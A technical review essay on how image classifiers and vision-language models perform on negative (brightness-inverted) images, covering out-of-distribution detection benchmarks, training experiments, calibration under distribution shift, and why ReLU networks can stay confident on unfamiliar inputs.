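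They also tried a score that used only the average and spread of the network's first-layer features, which reflect a picture's style more than its content. It separated MNIST digits from letters almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.79. A detector could therefore do very well on the older kind of test without identifying what the pictures show. It would presumably flag a negative digit as well, since negation turns a mostly black picture mostly white.

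*OpenOOD v1.5* applied the same change to ImageNet by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected test set to the known pictures. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02 to 60.79 on the harder new classes and from 85.23 to 72.32 on the easier ones. The benchmark's developers regard flagging the added pictures as undesirable, because systems usually withhold their answers for flagged pictures, and some of those answers may be right.

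The network's answers may also be wrong, and full-spectrum scoring ignores this. The network in these tests classified 76.18% of the ordinary pictures correctly but 54.35% of the enlarged set. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept every picture in that set, including the roughly 46% that the network mislabelled.

*ImageNet-OOD* shows how much the choice of goal affects the results. In new-class detection, every picture of a known class should score higher than every picture of a new class. In failure detection, the pictures that should score high are the ones the classifier gets right. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 networks for the maximum softmax probability and for ViM, a newer detector that also uses the network's features. The pictures and the scores are the same under both goals:

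| Known-class pictures | Softmax, new-class goal | Softmax, failure goal | ViM, new-class goal | ViM, failure goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5 | 80.8 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| Artistic renditions | 48.0 | 76.1 | 35.9 | 67.1 |
| Sketches | 46.4 | 76.8 | 31.8 | 64.7 |

Softmax confidence is close to useless for detecting new classes on these pictures, but it is moderately good for detecting failures, because much of the low confidence falls on pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Failure detection is close to the standard that accepts either the right label or low confidence, but it is stricter because it also penalises low confidence in a right answer.

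ViM does worse than plain confidence in every row. One of the paper's examples suggests why. ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and with 98% confidence after the researchers zoomed in. ViM scored the original higher than 99% of the new-class pictures, but the zoomed version higher than only 61.6% of them. A system that relied on ViM would be much more likely to withhold its answer for the zoomed photograph, even though that answer was correct.

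Recent work has not settled on one convention. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors on pictures whose appearance has been changed and counts flagging them as a success. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes full-spectrum tests, which count flagging such pictures as an error. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses both conventions. It treats ObjectNet photographs, which show everyday objects in unusual positions, as in-distribution, but in another version of the test it treats sketches of known objects as out-of-distribution.

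*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that full-spectrum tests don't control for differences in appearance between the known and new classes. Its benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, matches the two groups in appearance. An equivalent test for negatives would compare negatives of known classes with negatives of new ones, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by responding to the reversed brightness.

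*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to identify the kind of shift instead of only detecting that a shift has occurred, because different shifts call for different responses. This would be particularly useful for negative images, since a system that detected a negative could invert it and classify the result.

### Objections to the test

Critics could object that ordinary cameras don't produce negatives and few attackers would bother to make them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection to most research on small perturbations. They wanted researchers who cited security as their reason for studying an attack to describe at least one realistic case. They looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with changes people can't detect, and found no compelling example.

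The attackers Gilmer and colleagues did find make large, obvious changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and viewers put up with it. The researchers call this a content-preserving perturbation, meaning the attacker may change anything as long as the content survives. A negative fits that description, and viewers could reverse it exactly with software.

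But Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker has an easier option. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, without knowing any machine learning. By that reasoning, negation isn't a serious threat to driverless cars. Accidental negatives are more plausible in medicine. The DICOM format for medical images has a setting that makes low values mean white, and a program that ignores it will pass a negative to the classifier.

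The main reason to use negatives, however, is to learn how classifiers behave, which doesn't require an attacker. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, separates this reason for studying adversarial examples from concern about real attackers and notes that people outside the field often confuse the two. Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that errors found by an attacker are still errors and worth removing if possible. Carlini (2021), in a talk urging researchers to attack real systems, said he wanted to learn something new from work on defences, not to gain robustness for its own sake.

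Rare errors can also become common without anyone intending it. The discussion of *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* gives the example of testing thousands of inputs to see which get the most clicks. If a classifier's mistakes attract clicks, this testing will find them.

Another objection is that negation is only one transformation, so a classifier that passes may still be confidently wrong about rotated or unusually coloured pictures. A failure is more informative than a pass, because nobody adjusted the pictures to fool that particular classifier.

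Engineers could also fix the problem by adding negatives to the training set. Gilmer and colleagues explain why this works against any method of attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model. Such a method produces a fixed population of pictures, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Negation is a method of this kind. But once a network has trained on negatives, they are no longer unfamiliar to it, so the test no longer measures how it responds to unfamiliar pictures.

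The test therefore depends on knowing what the network was trained on, which can be difficult. AutoAugment, a popular set of training transformations, includes inversion, so a network can train on negatives without its users realising. A network trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures has probably seen some too. If such a network passes, the result may show only that negatives were familiar, and the tester would need a different transformation to find out how it treats unfamiliar pictures.

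The last objection is that withholding an answer makes a classifier less useful when people can easily see what the picture shows. How much less useful depends on what happens after the refusal. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, refusing is better whenever the chance of being right is below 0.9. Gilmer and colleagues point out that driverless cars already have to cope with missing stop signs, so a car's designers should have some plan for a sign that the classifier fails to identify. A hospital has doctors who can read the scans a classifier refuses, but a classifier that refers every unusual scan to them saves little work. A classifier that recognises most negatives can therefore be much more useful than one that refuses them all, even if both make equally few confident errors.

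## What classifiers predict on negative images

In the 2017 experiments, Hosseini and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ordinary pictures, then tested them on new pictures and their negatives. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can respond to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. The researchers used LeNet-5 for MNIST digits and smaller versions of VGG, a popular design at the time, for CIFAR-10 and the road signs.

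| Test pictures | Network | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-type, 5 layers | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-type, 6 layers | 80.86% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-type, 7 layers | 82.78% | 45.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-type, 8 layers | 83.17% | 46.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-type, 9 layers | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Road signs, colour | VGG-type, 8 layers | 98.54% | 12.66% |
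| Road signs, grey | VGG-type, 8 layers | 98.12% | 12.29% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the road signs, Hosseini and colleagues give a chance accuracy of 3.76%, which is higher than one in 43, presumably because their guesser favoured the more common signs. All the networks therefore did better than chance on negatives, but the road-sign networks lost most of their accuracy, while people lost less than two percentage points on the same kind of picture.

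The two road-sign results are almost identical, although one network was given only greyscale images. Reversed hues can't explain that network's errors, so reversed brightness alone is enough to make accuracy collapse.

### Why some datasets suffered more

Hosseini and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by how much pictures within a class vary. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network trained on them has to learn to ignore colour to some extent. Pictures of the same road sign look very similar, which makes colour and brightness reliable cues. MNIST digits differ only in shape, but they are all white on black, so the training set contains no examples of the reverse.

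This is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in their number of classes and in what they show, and LeNet-5 has a different design from the other networks. A better test would be to recolour the road signs at random, retrain the same network on them and see whether it classifies negatives more accurately.

LeNet-5 predicted "4" and "6" far too often on negative digits, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that it only partly recognised the digits.

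On CIFAR-10, increasing network depth from five layers to nine raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ordinary images and 9.3 points on negative images. The accuracy gap between the two narrowed only from 39.7 points to 36.1.

Longer training had the opposite effect. Accuracy on negatives tended to fall as training continued, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed close to accuracy on ordinary validation images. An engineer who tracked only test and validation accuracy would miss the decline on negatives.

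### The mirrored digits

Surprisingly, data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, made accuracy on negatives worse. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and reflected copies of the MNIST digits, accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed, at 99.25%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65% to 12.38%, little better than guessing. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results, and concluded that augmentation had made the network fit the look of its training data too closely.

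The reflections make this result hard to interpret. Augmentation is supposed to preserve the label, but a mirrored 2 or 7 isn't a digit, and reflecting a 6 both left to right and top to bottom turns it into a 9 that would still be labeled "6". The paper doesn't give the direction of the reflections, but any direction would make the labels wrong for several of the ten digits. The network evidently learned to handle these copies without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. Still, the experiment combined shifts, which are a sensible alteration, with reflections, which are not, and testing shifts alone would have separated their effects.

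It isn't obvious why training on mirrored digits would make negatives harder to classify. Perhaps it's because the extra copies were also all white on black, so they trained the network further on the brightness pattern that negation reverses.

Accuracy on negative digits also varies a lot between training runs. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) repeated the basic test with another small network and found that accuracy fell from 99.1% to 29.0%, give or take 10.1 points over six runs. With that much variation, a single result of 12% would not be remarkable, although Hosseini and colleagues saw the drop repeatedly.

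Other kinds of augmentation can help with unfamiliar pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, traced some networks' unusually good results on noisy and low-contrast pictures to training with random crops, colour distortion and blur. They didn't test negatives, but their finding is a reason not to generalise from the mirrored digits to all augmentation.

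### How the design of a network matters

The simplest classifier applies the linear step z = Wx + b directly to the pixels and passes the result to softmax. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) proves that such a classifier can't be good at both pictures and their negatives. Suppose that the pixel scale is centred on zero, so that negation turns x into −x, and leave out the constant b. The logits for the negative are then

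W(−x) = −Wx = −z.

The class with the highest logit now has the lowest. Every picture that the classifier got right therefore becomes an error in negative, which gives

R + R̄ ≤ 1,

where R is accuracy on the originals and R̄ is accuracy on the negatives. A linear classifier that gets 92% of the originals right can get at most 8% of the negatives right. Training on both doesn't remove the limit, so average accuracy over the two sets can't exceed 50%.

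If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the bias b is included, the logit for class k becomes c_k − z_k, where c_k is the same for every picture. The order of the classes is therefore only roughly reversed, and the limit is no longer exact. Even so, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a linear softmax classifier trained on ordinary MNIST digits classified 0% of the negatives correctly. When they trained it on both the ordinary digits and their negatives, its accuracy was only about 15%, even on the training pictures.

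The proof doesn't apply to networks with several layers. These networks usually set negative values to zero between layers, so they can use one set of units for light strokes on dark and another for dark strokes on light. But they have to learn the second set from examples of dark strokes on light, and ordinary MNIST digits include none.

The same 2018 study compared several network designs trained only on ordinary digits. Fully connected networks, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, got about 8% of the negatives right. A convolutional network got 12.2% right. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the average and spread of the values inside a network steady during training, raised this to 28.3%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on negatives from 21.4% to 38.7%.

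Building the second set of units into the network works far better. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields* added two kinds of fixed filter modelled on cells in the eye. On-centre filters respond to a light spot with dark surroundings, and off-centre filters respond to the reverse. Negating a digit roughly swaps the responses of the two kinds, so the network still receives a usable outline. With these filters, the network classified 93.9% of the negative digits correctly without training on any negatives, compared with 29.0% for the basic network. Digits suit this design because their brightness carries no information about their class.

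### Training on negatives

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary pictures and trained them further on negatives alone. Accuracy on negatives rose with the number used in training, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. They also trained networks only on negatives, and these were poor at recognising ordinary pictures. Networks seem to have the same trouble in both directions, which suggests that negatives are difficult only because they are unfamiliar.

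*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the earlier finding as a trade, in which engineers can improve results on negatives by sacrificing performance on regular images. Most of this sacrifice is avoidable. In 2018, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with eight layers on both versions at once:

| CIFAR-10 training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on negatives |
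|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary and negative | 78.3% | 78.5% |

The cost was 1.4 points on ordinary pictures. On MNIST there was no cost, and the network scored about 99.5% on both versions.

They then deliberately mislabeled the negatives, giving each one the next class on the list, so that a negative car was labeled "bird". The network learned this too, getting 75.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and giving the assigned wrong label to 75.7% of the negatives. In the MNIST version, it scored 99.5% on ordinary digits and 0% on negatives when judged against their true labels.

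Three networks that were each 99.5% accurate on ordinary digits scored 0%, 28.3% and 99.5% on negatives, a difference that testing only on familiar images would not reveal.

A network can also learn to handle negatives of classes that it has only seen in their ordinary form. Hosseini and colleagues trained on all the ordinary pictures plus the negatives of nine classes, then tested on negatives of the tenth:

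| Network | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 15.6% | 75.8% |

The high scores somewhat overstate how well the network handles negatives, because the test pictures were negatives of pictures it had seen in training. The zeros could have arisen because negatives in training always had one of the other nine labels, so the network could have learned that a negative never belongs to the tenth class. Random confusion is probably not the cause, since it would give about 10%.

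The variety of the negatives mattered as well as their number. With 10,000 negative training digits, the network did better on the excluded classes when the negatives came from eight classes than when they came from four. This supports the 2017 explanation based on diversity more directly than the comparison between datasets does.

Adding ordinary and negative pictures of the letters A to J to the training set raised accuracy on negative digits from 29.1% to 99.8%, again measured on negatives of training pictures. Adding random noise and its negatives left accuracy at about 30%. The network apparently had to be trained on pictures with shapes in them to learn to ignore brightness.

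Adding 10 to 100 negative letters to the training set reduced accuracy on negative digits to 0%. Letters and digits had separate labels, so the network may have learned that reversed brightness meant "letter". With 10,000 negative letters, accuracy reached 99%. Accidental exposure to negatives is therefore hard to interpret, because a few in a training set could make a classifier worse on this test, while many could make it much better.

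### Accuracy without confidence

The 2017 paper measured accuracy on negatives but gave no confidence figures for them, so it doesn't by itself show that the networks were overconfident. LeNet-5 got 65.35% of the negative digits wrong. Its failure rate, the share answered wrongly with confidence above the threshold, could be anywhere from zero to 65.35%, depending on its confidence in those wrong answers.

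The 2018 study came closer, because it compared the probabilities that a network gave to a picture and to its negative. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_i P(x)_i log [P(x)_i / P(1 − x)_i],

where P(x)_i is the probability of class i for the picture x. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Hosseini and colleagues used it to check whether a network had learned to ignore the reversal of brightness.

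D can't be used to tell whether a wrong answer was confident. Suppose a network gives an ordinary 3 a probability of almost exactly 1 for "3". Every other term in the sum for D is then almost zero, so D is close to −log q, where q is the probability of "3" for the negative. If q is 0.001, D is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms) whether the remaining 0.999 is all on "6", which is a very confident error, or spread evenly over the other nine digits, which gives a confidence of only 0.111.

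### Larger and newer models

No one seems to have published a test of plain negatives on large pretrained image classifiers or on CLIP, a widely used network trained to match pictures with their captions. The closest recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and write an answer.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested how 49 kinds of alteration affected such models, including full inversion. Their main comparison covers nine models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks harder questions from academic subjects. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points for some of the simpler alterations:

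| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down reflection | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Left-right reflection | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Removing colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapping colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The nine models averaged about 88% on ordinary MMBench pictures and about 78% on negatives, a loss of about 10 points. The CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 lost 36 to 40 points, but the losses aren't directly comparable because those networks named objects, while the newer models chose from a few written answers. The newer models were probably also trained on some negatives.

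Saxena and colleagues overstate the difference between the two question sets when they conclude from it that perception depends on absolute colour relationships while reasoning doesn't. The models relied much less on the pictures in MMMU-Pro. Removing the picture lowered their scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Negation removed about 22% of the benefit of having a picture on MMBench and about 12% on MMMU-Pro, so the effect on MMBench was about twice as large by this measure, compared with seven times as large in points.

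Some of the MMBench loss may occur because negation changes the correct answer. Some questions compare objects' attributes or are about a picture's style, and a negative can reverse which of two objects is darker. Saxena and colleagues didn't have people answer the same questions about the negatives, so their figures can't separate these cases from model errors.

The losses in the table suggest that brightness matters more than colour for these models, as it did for the road-sign networks. Removing all colour lowered scores by less than a third as much as negation did. Solarisation, which reverses only the pixels brighter than a chosen level, also lowered scores considerably. Reversing pixels above 200, on the scale from 0 to 255, reduced the MMBench score by 5.6 points, and reversing those above 64 reduced it by about 10, roughly as much as a full negative did.

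In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) replaced every hue in a set of pictures with its opposite and kept the brightness the same. Six people and three networks trained on ImageNet sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, and the networks did about as well as the people. The change is roughly what negation does to colour, without its reversal of light and dark.

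Some changes of colour reduce accuracy more. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), laying a primary colour over pictures reduced median accuracy from 85.7% to 81.0% for 63 people and from 76.2% to 38.1% for three networks. With only three networks tested, the networks' drop was not statistically significant.

The larger comparison by Geirhos and colleagues in 2021 tested 52 models, including CLIP, and 90 people on 17 collections of altered pictures. These included sketches, silhouettes and the pictures with opposite hues, but no plain negatives. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the study compared the models with human recognition at a glance. The best models matched or beat people on most collections, and the biggest improvement came from larger training sets, with up to 940 million pictures. More training data might therefore help with negatives too, but the vision-language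 models lost ten points on MMBench, so it may not solve the problem.

Saxena and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right. A model asked for a single letter gives the same "B" whether its confidence is high or low, so even the most recent results don't show how confident models were in their wrong answers.

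## Why a network can stay confident on a negative image

A wrong label on a negative image does little harm if the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold for withholding labels. For a very simple classifier, a few lines of algebra give the confidence on a negative from the scores on the original image.

### A linear classifier with two classes

Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs with a single number, the margin

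m(x) = u·x + c,

where x is the list of pixel values, u holds one weight for each value and c is a constant. The margin is the cat logit minus the dog logit, so softmax gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A positive margin means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and a larger margin in either direction means higher confidence.

Replacing x with 1 − x gives

m(1 − x) = Σ_i u_i − u·x + c = K − m(x), where K = Σ_i u_i + 2c.

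K is the same for every picture. If a photograph of a cat has a margin of 4, the classifier answers "cat" with probability 0.982. Its answer on the negative depends on K:

| K | Margin on the negative | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | Dog | 0.982 |
| 1 | −3 | Dog | 0.953 |
| 2 | −2 | Dog | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0 | Tie | 0.500 |
| 8 | 4 | Cat | 0.982 |

The margin on a blank mid-grey rectangle is K/2, so a classifier with K = 0 is undecided about a blank picture, which seems sensible. But it also gives every negative the opposite label, with the same confidence as the original.

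The classifier's confidence on this cat's negative falls to about one half only when K is near 4. But when K is 4, a photograph of a dog with a margin of −4 has a negative with a margin of 8, which the classifier calls a cat with probability 0.9997. Whatever K is, the classifier mislabels at least one of these two negatives with a confidence of 0.982 or more.

The classifier's confidence depends on how far the picture is from the boundary between the classes. The formula doesn't include the picture's distance from the training data. As the cat gradually fades into its negative with K = 0, the margin falls linearly from 4 to −4. Confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.5 at the halfway point, where the picture is blank grey, then rises back to 0.982 for "dog" as the picture moves even further from the original. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) also argues that classifiers that learn a boundary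 between classes give high confidence to unfamiliar inputs far from that boundary.

### More than two classes

With several classes, negation changes each logit from z_k to c_k − z_k, where c_k is a constant for class k. If these constants are all equal, they cancel in the softmax, and the probability of class k on the negative is proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is its probability on the original. The least likely class then becomes the most likely. For example, if the original image has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, the probability of horse on the negative is 0.705.

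The confidence on the negative therefore depends on the gaps between the classes at the bottom of the original ranking. Here are two possible sets of logits for a ten-class classifier:

| Logits on the original | Confidence on the original | Confidence on the negative |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for the right class, 0 for the other nine | 0.992 | 0.111 |
| 7 for the right class, −5 for one class, 0 for the other eight | 0.993 | 0.949 |

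On the original, the two classifiers give almost the same probabilities, except that the second gives one wrong class 0.000006 instead of 0.0009, which hardly matters for ordinary pictures. On the negative, the first classifier spreads its probability evenly over the nine wrong classes, while the second is confident in one of them. A linear classifier can therefore have low confidence on negatives, but only by chance.

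### What negation does inside a ReLU network

Most of the networks in this research have several layers with a ReLU function between them. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so each unit computes max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

A first-layer unit with a = x₁ − x₂ detects places where the left pixel is brighter than the right one. If the two pixels are 0.9 and 0.2, the unit outputs 0.7. In the negative they are 0.1 and 0.8, so a = −0.7 and the output is zero. A second unit with a = x₂ − x₁ is off for the original and outputs 0.7 for the negative. More generally, negation changes a first-layer sum from a to C − a, where C is the sum of the unit's weights plus twice its constant. For edge detectors C is usually close to zero, so negation switches off most of those that were on and switches on their opposites. A unit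 that responds to overall brightness has a larger C and may stay on for both images.

The next layer then receives combinations of features that the training pictures never produced. In an MNIST digit, a white vertical stroke has a dark-to-light edge on its left and a light-to-dark edge on its right. A second-layer unit could detect strokes by adding the two edge signals. In the negative, the stroke's edges are in the opposite order, so the unit stays off there. But the gap between two strokes is now white with black on either side, so the unit responds to the gap. In a negative 0, it would respond to the hole in the middle as if it were a thick stroke.

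Measurements in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* support the first step of this explanation. The paper's fixed on-center and off-center filters roughly swapped their responses on inverted digits.

A negative image produces an unusual combination of features, but the features aren't weak, because negation preserves the strength of every edge. Strong features can produce large logits, and a ReLU unit doesn't reduce its output when the combination is unfamiliar. The features' contributions can also cancel out, leaving the logits close together and confidence low. This explains how high confidence is possible, but not how often it occurs.

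### The theorem about distant inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof works as follows:

1. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. Each pattern of active units has its own V and a, and applies in one region of the space of possible inputs.
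2. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't enter it again. As α grows, αx therefore ends up in one region and stays there.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. The gaps between logits grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns ever larger gaps into a probability that approaches 1.

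For example, if the logits of two classes differ by 0.5α, confidence is 0.622 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing all the logits by a constant only means that it takes a larger α to reach the same confidence.

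The theorem doesn't settle what happens with negatives, because it needs inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values stop at 1, so a picture with even one white pixel leaves the permitted range as soon as α exceeds 1. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A negative also isn't a scaled copy of the original, since scaling leaves black pixels black. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead, negation multiplies each value by −1, which moves the picture to the opposite side of the centre at the same distance.

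*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same reasoning about regions to design a network with an extra class that dominates far from the data. Its guarantee also concerns inputs scaled without limit, so it doesn't cover negative images.

Hein and colleagues tested what happens within the pixel range. They scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut every value above 1 back to 1. Confidence stayed above 95% in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, depending on which of four datasets the network had trained on. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor α was 8.1. At that factor, every value above about 0.12 becomes 1, so the result is mostly white with some darker specks. So very confident answers are easy to produce without leaving the pixel range. But they chose each α to make the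 network confident, while a negative image is made without regard to the network's confidence.

They also proved that some kinds of classifier don't have high confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to an input's scores, and its contribution shrinks rapidly as its distance from the input grows. Far from all the examples, every contribution is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes. Such a network could well have low confidence on a negative MNIST digit, whose white background puts it far from every training digit. Pixel distance would be less useful for photographs, because two ordinary photographs of dogs can also be very far apart.

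### What the training data leave undecided

The usual training loss for one picture is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the right class. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss over the training pictures. If those pictures include no negatives, two networks with the same probabilities on every training picture have the same loss, even if one is 99% confident on every negative and the other spreads its probability evenly across the classes.

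The network uses the same weights for every input, so training on ordinary pictures also affects its confidence on negatives, though not necessarily in a useful direction. In the two-class model, raising the margin from 4 to 8 lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, so training can keep increasing the weights after the classifier gets every picture right. If K starts at 1, doubling u and c to reach the larger margin also doubles K and raises the confidence of the wrong answer on the negative from 0.953 to 0.998.

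Hosseini and colleagues note that networks usually classify their training pictures with very high confidence, and that small random changes rarely alter the answer. Neither fact is a reason to expect lower confidence on a picture unlike anything in the training set.

Adversarial training has the same limitation outside its norm bound. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* gives an example in which an MNIST image of a 2 fades gradually into a 7. A network with standard adversarial training stayed highly confident along the way, even on blends that were not sensible digits.

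If training doesn't determine how confident a network is on unfamiliar inputs, that confidence should vary a lot between networks, and there is some evidence that it does. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested an MNIST network on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs and found an average confidence of 87%. Hein and colleagues ran much the same test on another MNIST network and found 49%. Both networks were trained on the same digits, though differences in their designs or training settings may explain the gap.

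### Measured confidence on unfamiliar pictures

Hein and colleagues measured average confidence for four ordinary networks on their own test pictures, on other collections and on smoothed random noise:

| Network trained on | Own test pictures | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 |
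| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar pictures in every case, but still far above the level of random guessing. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms, where its confidence averaged 0.738. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, average confidence reached 1.000 for all four networks.

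Confidence could still be a useful warning despite these averages. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results on using softmax confidence to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Many of the AUROCs are above 90, including 98.8 for telling MNIST digits from Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

A network with a high AUROC can still make some confident errors. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* also tested an MNIST network on Omniglot characters, after removing those that looked like digits. The network assigned a confidence of 1, to the limit of the computer's precision, to 5,644 images, and 343 of these were Omniglot characters that no confidence threshold could have rejected.

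Confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) compared ImageNet-O with ordinary ImageNet pictures and found this for standard networks and for groups of networks that average their predictions. This is partly because ImageNet-O's makers kept pictures that had fooled a similar network. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) generated inputs, far from the training data, that a network classified confidently. Both papers used inputs selected or generated to cause confident errors, so their results are weak evidence of how often a negative would cause one.

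### Calibration when the pictures change

Good calibration on ordinary test pictures doesn't guarantee good calibration on altered ones. For an extreme example, suppose the two-class model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary pictures, so that it is right 98.2% of the time when its confidence is 0.982. With K = 0, the negatives of those pictures also get a confidence of 0.982, but always for the opposite class, so the model is right on only 1.8% of them. Temperature scaling would lower its confidence on the originals and the negatives by the same amount, so no confidence threshold could withhold the wrong answers without also withholding the right ones.

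Real networks also lose calibration when pictures change, though less dramatically. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested networks on 80 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, made from 16 kinds of alteration at five strengths. Negation wasn't among them. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) at three points when the altered versions are ranked from best to worst calibrated:

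| Dataset and method | Quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |

For the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 alterations, the average gap between the ordinary network's confidence and its accuracy was at least about 29 percentage points. Temperature scaling helped at every point in the table, but it removed a smaller share of the error where calibration was worse. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 61% lower at the first point but only about 38% lower at the last. Averaging the predictions of several networks generally worked better. Doubling the number of filters did not improve calibration at medium or high strengths.

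Ovadia and colleagues also rotated and shifted MNIST digits by increasing amounts. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary digits, but on the altered ones it did worse than nearly every other method except leaving the network uncorrected. When shown pictures of letters instead, the networks still gave high-confidence answers with most methods.

These networks are now old. The newer ones that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025 drifted in the same direction but started out underconfident.

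Of the changes in these tests, those to brightness and colour are the most similar to negation. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without defences against small perturbations on strongly corrupted pictures. The defended networks were generally much less overconfident. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better overall, but it did so worse than that of ordinary networks under fog or changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. A defence that makes confidence more reliable on most corruptions may therefore not help with negatives, though the comparison is imperfect because negation reverses brightness, while these corruptions mostly shift or compress it.

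### Confidence on negatives themselves

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of an ordinary network's confidence on plain negatives. Published accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how low that confidence would have to be for the network to be calibrated, because a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. Any gap between the two is a lower limit on the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE).

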